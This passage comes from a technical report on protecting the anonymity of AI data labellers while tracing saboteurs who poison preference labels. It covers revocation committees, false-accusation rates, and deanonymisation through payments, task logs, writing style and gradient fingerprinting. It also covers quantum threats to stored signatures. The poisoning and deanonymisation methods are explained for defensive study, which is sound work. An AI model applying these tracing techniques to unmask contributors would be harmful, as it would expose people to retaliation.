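5. Each user's software checks whether it holds a share for that credential and, if so, sends it to the issuer. With shares from more than half of the committee, the issuer can reconstruct the identity.

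Ruth and everyone else would see the request. An issuer that wanted to identify all 1,000 labellers would have to make 1,000 public requests.

The issuer can avoid the announcement if it controls more than half of a committee, for instance through invented users. This is a concern for labelling because the vendor enrols the labellers. If 30% of the accounts belonged to the vendor, it would have a majority in about one in ten committees of nine people. With committees of 101, the chance would be less than one in 50,000, but at least 51 people would have to respond to every legitimate request.

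Getting responses may be hard. *Publicly Auditable Privacy Revocation in Practice* (2021), a thesis that implemented the scheme before the scheme was published, notes that revocation depends on other users' help. Labellers on a six-week contract may have left by the time the trainer discovers a problem. Gentile describes an extension in which each committee passes its shares to a new anonymous committee before the next period starts.

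A PAPR credential also shows the same public key whenever its holder uses it, so it works like a pseudonym. A labeller would need a new credential for every label that should stay unlinkable.

### Finding out later whether someone traced you

*Accountable Metadata-Hiding Escrow* (Kohlweiss and Miers, 2015) lets users check afterwards whether an authority was able to identify them. Each user receives a certificate for a limited period that contains an encryption key, and every signature carries the user's identity encrypted under that key. The authority derives the key from one of two master keys: the tracing key, whose secret it knows, or the private key, whose secret nobody should know.

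In the small group, let the tracing key be $(2, 8)$ and the private key $(2, 13)$. The authority picks a random number, say 4, and raises both parts of one of the keys to that power. If it wants to trace Ruth, she gets $(16, 2)$, and otherwise she gets $(16, 18)$. In a group of realistic size, she can't tell which kind of key she has. When the period ends, the authority reveals the 4. Ruth calculates $2^4=16$ and $13^4=18$. If these match her key, she knows that nobody could trace her.

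This method doesn't prevent abuse. A corrupt authority can give everyone a tracing key, but it can't later prove to them that it didn't. Kohlweiss and Miers expect the risk of discovery to deter mass surveillance. They recommend such a system only where the alternative is escrow without accountability or no cryptographic protection. The check is also useless if whoever set up the system kept the secret that belongs to the private key.

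The basic version suits trainers poorly because the authority has to decide whom to trace before they sign. A trainer who discovers a poisoned label from March can no longer choose to trace its signer. An extended version can recover past signatures, but only when the suspect renews their certificate, so it doesn't work on a saboteur who has left for good. The signatures are also large, at 11 to 45 kilobytes each, or 2.2 to 9 gigabytes for the running example. Kohlweiss and Miers themselves call the scheme mostly of theoretical interest.

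### When a genuine label looks like sabotage

These safeguards all concern who wrote a label, and none can show whether the label was harmful. Non-frameability prevents anyone from forging Ruth's signature on a poisoned label, but the trainer can still mistake one of her genuine labels for poison.

This gap exists even where the rules are precise. Mishra and colleagues prove that an honest client can't receive a fault it didn't cause, but the proof assumes that both servers report truthfully. If both servers falsely reported that an honest client's update was too long, the log would record a fault against a genuine submission.

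Tracing methods make mistakes without any dishonesty. Rose and colleagues warn that false accusations can have legal consequences for innocent data owners, which is why they chose such a strict cutoff. Suppose the trainer's method wrongly flags 0.1% of honest labels. The 990 honest labellers submitted 198,000 labels, so about 198 of these are false flags. The chance that a particular honest labeller has at least one is

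$$1 - 0.999^{200} \approx 18\%,$$

which makes about 180 people. If one flag were enough for an accusation, the trainer would accuse 180 honest labellers along with at most ten saboteurs. Requiring several linked flags reduces the number sharply, as long as the errors are independent.

| Linked flags required | Honest labellers accused at a 0.1% error rate | Honest labellers accused at a 1% error rate |
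|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 857 |
| 2 | 17 | 589 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 320 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 141 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 51 |

At an error rate of 0.1%, a threshold of five flags seems to protect honest people almost perfectly. A saboteur with 100 poisoned labels would still easily exceed it, though one who spreads the poison over many accounts would not. But if the true error rate is 1%, the same threshold accuses about 51 honest people. The trainer therefore has to measure the error rate before choosing a threshold, for example by running the tracing method on ordinary failures of a model known to be clean.

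### Why errors fall on the same people

A method that is accurate on average can still lead to accusations against honest people, because false flags are rarely independent. Suppose five pharmacists do all the comparisons about medicine doses for children, 200 each. The model gives a dangerous answer about a child's dose, and the trainer looks for the labels that influenced it most. These will mostly be the pharmacists' labels, since hardly anyone else's resemble the failure. If the method flags a fifth of them, there are 200 false flags, which is still about 0.1% of all honest labels. But each pharmacist has about 40 flags, and the other 985 honest labellers have none. A threshold of five flags, or even 20, would lead to accusations against only the pharmacists among the honest labellers, although they know the subject best.

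Clients in federated learning face the same problem. Jia and colleagues needed their second score because honest clients with many examples of the target label looked like attackers. Rose and colleagues gave all owners nearly the same mix of data, so their tests don't show how their method would treat a specialist.

Other causes also produce errors in clusters. A labeller who misreads one line of the instructions may repeat the mistake 40 times. It would be fairer to count this as one fault, since making the same mistake 40 times is hardly stronger evidence of sabotage than making it five times. If the trainer's answer key is wrong, labellers who answer correctly are flagged.

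The trainer can reduce the risk of a false accusation by comparing a suspect with others who worked on the same subject. If all five pharmacists have about 40 flags, the flags probably reflect the subject, but if one has 40 and the others have three each, that person's labels are worth investigating. When a subject has only one specialist, the trainer can instead ask another expert to judge a mix of that person's flagged and unflagged labels, without revealing which are which.

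### Appealing without a name

Labellers can appeal only if they know they have been accused, and the trainer can't write to people whose names it doesn't know. It could instead publish the serial numbers of the labels it has flagged, and each labeller's software could check the list. Proofs like Diaz and Lehmann's would let a labeller link an appeal to the flagged labels without revealing who they are. The labeller would also need to see the failure that was traced, the tracing method and the cutoff for flagging labels. Otherwise, they could only insist that they had worked carefully.

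The appeal should come after linking and before opening. If the trainer mistakenly discards Ruth's labels or bans her, it can restore the labels or lift the ban, but it can't make her anonymous again once her name is revealed. VeilFL's two stages allow for such an appeal, because a client's faults can be linked to each other before anyone learns the client's name.

Blazy and colleagues also mention deniable group signatures, which let an opener prove that a particular member did not make a signature. This could clear a wrongly suspected labeller without exposing the real author. But an employer could misuse it by demanding such a proof from every labeller, since the one who couldn't provide it would be the author.

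### Who decides what counts as misuse

The lecture slides *Revocable Privacy* by Feij, Berendsen and de Haan, which draw on work by Lueks and colleagues, define revocable privacy as a guarantee that users stay anonymous unless they break a predefined rule. The slides distinguish several kinds of rule. A machine can apply a threshold rule, which takes effect when someone does something a certain number of times, but a decision rule needs human judgement, for instance about whether a message is offensive.

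A machine can check whether someone submitted two updates in one round, but deciding whether a label was sabotage takes judgement, even after a careful investigation. Whoever makes that judgement effectively controls who stays anonymous, which is dangerous if they work for the trainer or the vendor. Suppose a labeller writes in a comment that the instructions reward unsafe medical advice, or keeps choosing the response the company likes less. The company might want to identify the labeller, and could call the labels poisoned to do so.

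The record contains only a hash of the conversation, so an opener who checks only the signature can't judge whether the label did any harm. To judge that, the opener needs to see the conversation and the evidence that connects it to a failure.

The company could also manufacture the evidence. Rose and colleagues point out that malicious users could report invented failures to incriminate a data owner, and suggest cryptographic commitments as a defence. But a company can incriminate a critic without inventing a failure, by trying prompts until the model gives a bad answer on a subject that the critic often labels. The influence scores will then point to the critic.

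The best protection is probably to take the decision out of the company's hands. Labellers could elect enough of the key holders that the others can't reach the threshold alone. Before anyone signs, the rules could define misuse and exclude opinions and complaints about the instructions from that definition. Labellers could also submit comments under ring signatures, which nobody can open.

### The law on pseudonymous contributions

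Under European Union law, the same pseudonymous data can be personal data for one party and not for another. The main authority is the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment of 4 September 2025 in *Case C-413/23 P*, which concerned the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks. The agency had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors and sent them to the consultancy Deloitte with codes instead of names. Deloitte never received the database linking the codes to the names, according to Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*. Several participants complained that the agency hadn't told them Deloitte would receive their data.

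According to Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025), the court held that the comments, as expressions of personal opinion, related to the people who wrote them. That reasoning clearly covers a labeller's written comments, and probably also a choice between two responses when the choice reflects the labeller's own view.

Whether the author is identifiable depends on the means a particular party is reasonably likely to use. The comments remained personal data for the agency, which had the key, but they may not be personal data for a recipient with no realistic way to identify who wrote them. In the running example, labels are therefore personal data for any party that can open signatures and name the signer. A trainer that receives only anonymous signatures may be in a position like Deloitte's. But if its contract entitles it to have signatures opened after five faults,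 it arguably has a realistic way to identify labellers, and the labels could be personal data for it too.

The duty to tell people who will receive their data doesn't depend on whether the recipient can identify them. Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data* explains that the court judged this duty from the agency's point of view at the time it collected the data. The agency had to name the recipients before the transfer, even if the data would not be personal data for them. The case concerned the regulation for EU institutions, but the General Data Protection Regulation, which applies to companies, defines personal data in the same way. A vendor that collects labels along with its labellers' identities should therefore tell the labellers from the start which trainers will receive their work, even if those trainers will never learn their names.

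## Ways to identify a contributor without opening a signature

All a trainer learns from a group signature is that one of the 1,000 enrolled labellers signed. These 1,000 people form the anonymity set, meaning everyone who, as far as an observer can tell, could have signed. The formal anonymity guarantee covers only the signature, not clues in the signed message, the connection that delivered it or the payment that followed. Mishra and colleagues therefore exclude identifying network and application metadata from VeilFL's anonymity guarantee.

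Each clue about a contributor shrinks the set of people who could have signed. If a label concerns two responses in Portuguese and only 40 labellers read Portuguese, one of those 40 wrote it, however good the cryptography is. Even a large set can protect someone badly if its members aren't equally likely to be the signer. For example, an observer may consider 1,000 people possible but be 90% sure that Ruth wrote the label.

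### Addresses, payments and task logs

The server that receives Ruth's labels sees her network address. If she always works from home, the server can link all her labels by that address without any linking key. If she hides her address, the server can still note the exact second at which her signed record arrives and compare it with a list of who was logged in, even though the record itself may give only a one-day window. Almashaqbeh and Ghodsi point out that some earlier systems for anonymous federated learning gave clients fixed pseudonyms, which are vulnerable to this kind of traffic analysis. Others relied on a trusted party to pass on messages, and that party knew who took part.

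Someone with access to payment records can identify a contributor by matching totals. Suppose labels have daily pseudonyms, and one pseudonym appears on 37 labels on Tuesday. If the vendor paid only one person for exactly 37 labels that day, anyone who can see the payroll can match the pseudonym to a name. If the labels can't be linked to one another, an observer has no total to look up.

The log of task assignments may be the worst leak. Every judgement has its own serial number, which the labeller signs. If the vendor's software recorded that it assigned number 88,214 to Ruth, anyone with the log can see that she made that judgement. To avoid this, labellers would have to collect their tasks anonymously too, for example by proving that they belong to the group instead of logging in under their own names.

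### Writing style

Some projects ask labellers to explain their choices, and a written explanation can identify its author. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut et al., 2026) tested whether language models could identify who wrote a single text without web access, a list of candidates or writing samples. One test used 15,136 reviews of papers submitted to ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public, yet Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of them. It also found the username behind 69% of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts in the past year.

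Text length affects how easily a contributor can be identified. In a smaller collection of private reviews, Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 68% of ordinary reviews but only 31% of meta-reviews, which are much shorter and came from just two people. An attacker can also use the model's reported confidence to judge which answers to trust. On the texts from public sources, answers with a reported confidence of at least 25% were right 87% of the time.

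Most labellers have published much less than these reviewers. Claude Opus 5.5 identified fewer than 2% of texts by authors it described as completely unfamiliar. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) describes a similar limit in an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. That model recognised the journalist Kelsey Piper from unpublished 150-word passages, but it could not identify people who had published nothing under their real names.

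A vendor doesn't need a model that already knows Ruth's writing, because it has a list of 1,000 names and probably some emails or job applications from each person. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of matching in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. They tried to find LinkedIn users' accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, after removing names and links from the accounts. A language model summarised what each account revealed about its owner, a search picked the 100 most similar accounts, and further models chose one or declined to guess. With 1,000 candidates, the method found 68% of the accounts, and 90% of its guesses were correct. With 89,000 candidates, it found 55%. These figures are probably too high for labellers, because the forum users had written more about themselves and had once linked their two profiles publicly.

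### The pattern of choices

A labeller who writes nothing still reveals something through their choices. In the classic demonstration, Narayanan and Shmatikov took film ratings that Netflix had released without customers' names and linked some of them to public IMDb profiles, using only a handful of films per person. This kind of matching gives more weight to films that few people discuss, because thousands of people may have liked the same blockbuster.

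Lermen and colleagues applied the same idea to 9,781 Reddit users, using language models. They compared what each person wrote about films in the largest film forum with what people wrote in five smaller ones. When the method was set so that 90% of its guesses were correct, it identified 3.1% of the users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

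To do the same with preference labels, an attacker needs something to compare them with, such as Ruth's choices on an earlier project where the vendor knew her name. If she was unusually cautious about medical advice on that project, a series of equally cautious choices under one handle suggests the handle is hers. A single cautious choice is weak evidence, because many people would have made it.

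### Recognising clients by their updates

Some federated learning systems place a shuffler between the clients and the server that removes names from the updates and mixes up their order. In *Fingerprint Attack*, Xu, Cohn and Ohrimenko tested whether a curious server could undo the shuffling.

Their attack uses the gradients of linear layers, the parts of a network that multiply an input $x$ by a table of weights $W$ and add a list of numbers $b$. For a single input, the gradient of the loss $L$ is

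$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial b}\, x^{\top}.$$

The gradient therefore reflects the input, and clients who train on similar text in every round send similar gradients. The server proceeds as follows:

1. It records all the updates it receives in each round.
2. It calculates the cosine between every update from one round and every update from the next.
3. It pairs up the updates so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
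4. It connects the pairs from round to round, which gives one chain of updates per client.

Suppose two hospitals send the updates $(4,1)$ and $(1,3)$ in one round, and the shuffler delivers $(2,5)$ and $(8,3)$ in the next. The cosine similarity is 0.99 between $(4,1)$ and $(8,3)$ and above 0.99 between $(1,3)$ and $(2,5)$. The opposite pairing gives 0.59 and 0.63, so the server can link each hospital's updates across the two rounds.

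Xu and colleagues trained a small language model with 20 clients, each of which had newsgroup posts on a single topic. The attack grouped every update correctly over ten rounds. Clustering all the updates at once was much less effective. The better of two standard methods reached a purity (the share of updates that belong to the most common client in their group) of 0.245, compared with 0.206 for random groups. In a second test with up to 70 speakers from a collection of dialogues, matching became harder as the number of clients grew but still worked well.

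The first test was easy because each client had its own topic, and the matching also relies on every client taking part in every round. The attack only links updates to each other, so the server would need other information to identify the client. Secure aggregation blocks the attack, but anyone with access to individual updates stored for later investigations could still try it.

### How linking shrinks the anonymity set

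Most of these clues reveal little about the author of a single label. Suppose each label comes with a clue that rules out half of the labellers. An unlinked label then has 500 possible authors, and so does each of a thousand other unlinked labels. If an observer knows that $k$ labels share an author and the clues are independent, the number of possible authors falls to about

$$\frac{1000}{2^{k}}.$$

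Five linked labels leave an average of about 31 people who fit by chance, and ten leave about one. The real author always fits too, so after ten labels the observer may still have to choose between two people. After 15, the chance that anyone else fits is about 3%.

Real clues are rarely independent. Ten labels from the same morning mostly repeat the same information about working hours. A choice between two responses, by itself, also tends to reveal less than one bit, the amount of information that halves the set of possible contributors. If 90% of labellers would choose the same response, an observer who knew everyone's preferences would learn 0.47 bits per choice on average. Identifying one person among 1,000 takes about ten bits, or at least 21 such choices. Other clues reveal much more. If only five labellers are pharmacists who judge medicine doses for children, a single label on that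 subject narrows the set to five people, even if it can't be linked to other labels.

A handle that stays the same across tasks lets an observer collect clues to the labeller's identity for as long as the labeller works. Anyone who matches the handle to the labeller then knows, without opening a signature, who wrote every label under it, including later ones. Converting labels in separate batches, with new handles for each batch, as Garms and Lehmann propose, limits how many clues an observer can combine.

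VeilFL's fault threshold is weaker for the same reason. Suppose 100 hospitals train a model together, a random half of them take part in each round, and someone watching the network can see which ones. After four faults linked to one handle, only about six hospitals besides the offender would have taken part in all the same rounds by chance, and after five, about three. With a threshold of $q=5$, an observer could narrow the offender down to a few hospitals before the identification committee is allowed to calculate its name.

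### Stored signatures and quantum computers

Trainers may keep labels for years, and someone may break the encryption inside the signatures in that time. In the basic scheme, Ruth's anonymity depends on nobody being able to calculate the opener's secret key $z$ from the public key $Z = g^z$. This is called the discrete logarithm problem, and a sufficiently large quantum computer could solve it with Shor's algorithm, known since 1994. Anyone with such a computer could calculate $z$ once and then open all 200,000 signatures. They would need the register to find the names, but could link every labeller's work without it.

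Splitting the key among a committee doesn't prevent this, because the attacker works from the public key and doesn't need any member's share. VeilFL's tracing pairs have the same weakness.

An attacker can copy group signatures now and decrypt the signers' identities later. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. They also describe a presidential order from June that requires the government's most important systems to adopt quantum-resistant methods for keys by 2030 and for digital signatures by 2031. Replacing ordinary signatures is less urgent because a forgery made in 2040 doesn't affect a label that the trainer verified and stored in 2026. But a group signature also contains the labeller's encrypted identity, which could still be exposed if someone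 decrypted it in 2040.

The rest of the signature is safer, because no amount of computing power can extract a name from it. A scheme without an opener, a linker or pseudonyms could keep Ruth anonymous even against a quantum computer, but the trainer couldn't tell which labels came from the same saboteur.

### Lattice-based group signatures

Lattice-based cryptography is the main alternative. It relies on problems such as finding secret numbers from many equations that each contain a small random error. Nobody knows a practical way to solve these problems at the sizes in use, even with a quantum computer. However, lattice-based group signatures are larger.

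*Floppy-Sized Group Signatures from Lattices* (Boschini, Camenisch and Neven, 2018) presented signatures of 910 kilobytes for a group of about 34 million people. *Shorter Lattice-Based Group Signatures via “Almost Free” Encryption and Other Optimizations* (Lyubashevsky, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) reduced the size to about 200 kilobytes for groups of any size.

| Scheme | One signature | 200,000 signatures |
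|---|---|---|
| Basic elliptic-curve scheme | 430 bytes | 86 MB |
| Boschini and colleagues | 910 kB | 182 GB |
| Lyubashevsky and colleagues | About 200 kB | About 40 GB |

A trainer can easily store 40 gigabytes. The added size matters even less in federated learning, since 200 kilobytes is under 0.2% of a 124-megabyte encrypted update in AnoFel.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how practical these schemes are. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) describe recent schemes as nearly efficient enough for practical use, if the security proof may treat a hash function as perfectly random. Delhom, Fouque and colleagues (2026), in *Lattice Group Signatures, Revisited*, write that efficient quantum-safe designs have so far been lacking. They propose one that hides fewer values in its zero-knowledge proofs, which are particularly complex with lattices. It is for groups with fixed membership, so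 it would not suit a vendor that hires new labellers every week.

#### The results of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that attacks structured lattices, whose regular algebraic form makes cryptographic schemes more efficient. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, gives the algorithm's running time as $n^{O(\log n)}$ when the number of structured blocks is fixed and their size $n$ grows. Increasing $n” therefore adds much less security than cryptographers had believed.

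The algorithm does not threaten the current US standards. CIRG estimates that even $2^{1000}$ quantum operations would be far too few to break the standards' smallest versions. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the attack has an advantage only at extremely large block sizes, whereas the standardised schemes use 256, 512 or 1,024.

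Compact group signatures typically use structured lattices too, so the result matters for them. Their designers will have to estimate how difficult the attack would be with their own parameters, which differ from those in the standards. For now, the result justifies larger safety margins but not abandoning lattices, although CIRG expects the attack to improve. Anthropic's other findings strengthen the case for unstructured lattices, but they would make group signatures larger.

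#### The official responses of December 2026

On 2 December, according to Matishak and Martin, US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some cryptography in current use but posed no immediate and widespread threat. The US standards agency, NIST (2026), responded the next day that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and urged organisations to adopt them faster.

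*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) distinguishes these undisclosed discoveries from the published lattice results. It collects unconfirmed reports that the discoveries affect 256-bit elliptic curves, possibly without a quantum computer. Such a weakness could matter more for stored labels than the lattice attack does. If it extended to BLS12-381, the curve assumed for the 430-byte signatures, someone might open those signatures much sooner. The official statements don't identify the affected algorithms, so a trainer can't yet judge this risk.

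A cautious design would encrypt each identity under both an elliptic-curve key and a lattice key, so that an attacker has to break both. CIRG recommends such combinations in general. The certificate could keep using elliptic curves for now, since breaking it later would not expose past signers, but the proof that connects it to the lattice encryption would make each signature much larger.

### Countermeasures and their cost to attribution

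A mixing network hides network addresses. Ruth's computer wraps each label in several layers of encryption, and each server in a chain removes one layer and shuffles the messages before passing them on. One honest server is enough to hide who sent which label. Like any anonymous channel, though, a mixing network makes rented accounts harder to spot.

Batching hides when each label arrived. If 50 labellers work during a given hour and 950 work at some point during the week, holding all labels until Sunday and shuffling them increases the anonymity set from 50 to 950. But the trainer then learns of a problem up to a week late, and can't see that 100 wrong labels arrived in a single night.

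Labellers can have a language model rewrite their comments before signing them. In *I Am No One*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) reduced the F1 score of authorship attribution on blog posts and reviews by 60% to 70%. Desai and colleagues consider rewriting only a partial defence, because the content still contains clues. Rewriting also makes an honest labeller's comments look like those of someone who copied everything from a chatbot. Replacing free text with a short list of reasons to tick would avoid both problems, but the trainer would lose detail that might explain an unusual label.

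Noise can hide the patterns in updates and choices. Xu and colleagues found that adding noise to updates weakened their attack, but also made the model worse and training less efficient. Noise also makes an update's influence score less precise, and the server can average out the error over many rounds only if it can link the updates.

Ruth's software could reverse 10% of her preference labels at random, so that no single label proves what she thought. In the running example, this would raise the error rate of sincere labels from 5% to 14%, or about 27,900 wrong labels. About 900 of the 1,000 poisoned labels would stay wrong, so only one in 32 wrong labels would be poisoned, compared with one in eleven without the reversals. Any saboteur could also claim that the software had reversed their labels.

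Deleting data early protects against future attacks, as long as nobody has already copied it. The vendor can delete connection and assignment logs within days with little effect on an investigation based on signatures. Deleting the signatures protects labellers if the encryption is later broken, but the trainer then can't link a poisoned label it discovers afterwards or prove to anyone else that an enrolled labeller wrote it. A reasonable compromise is to delete the signatures when the deadline for penalties passes. If that deadline is 100 days, a saboteur escapes if their poisoned labels go unnoticed for longer, and their other labels stay in the dataset.
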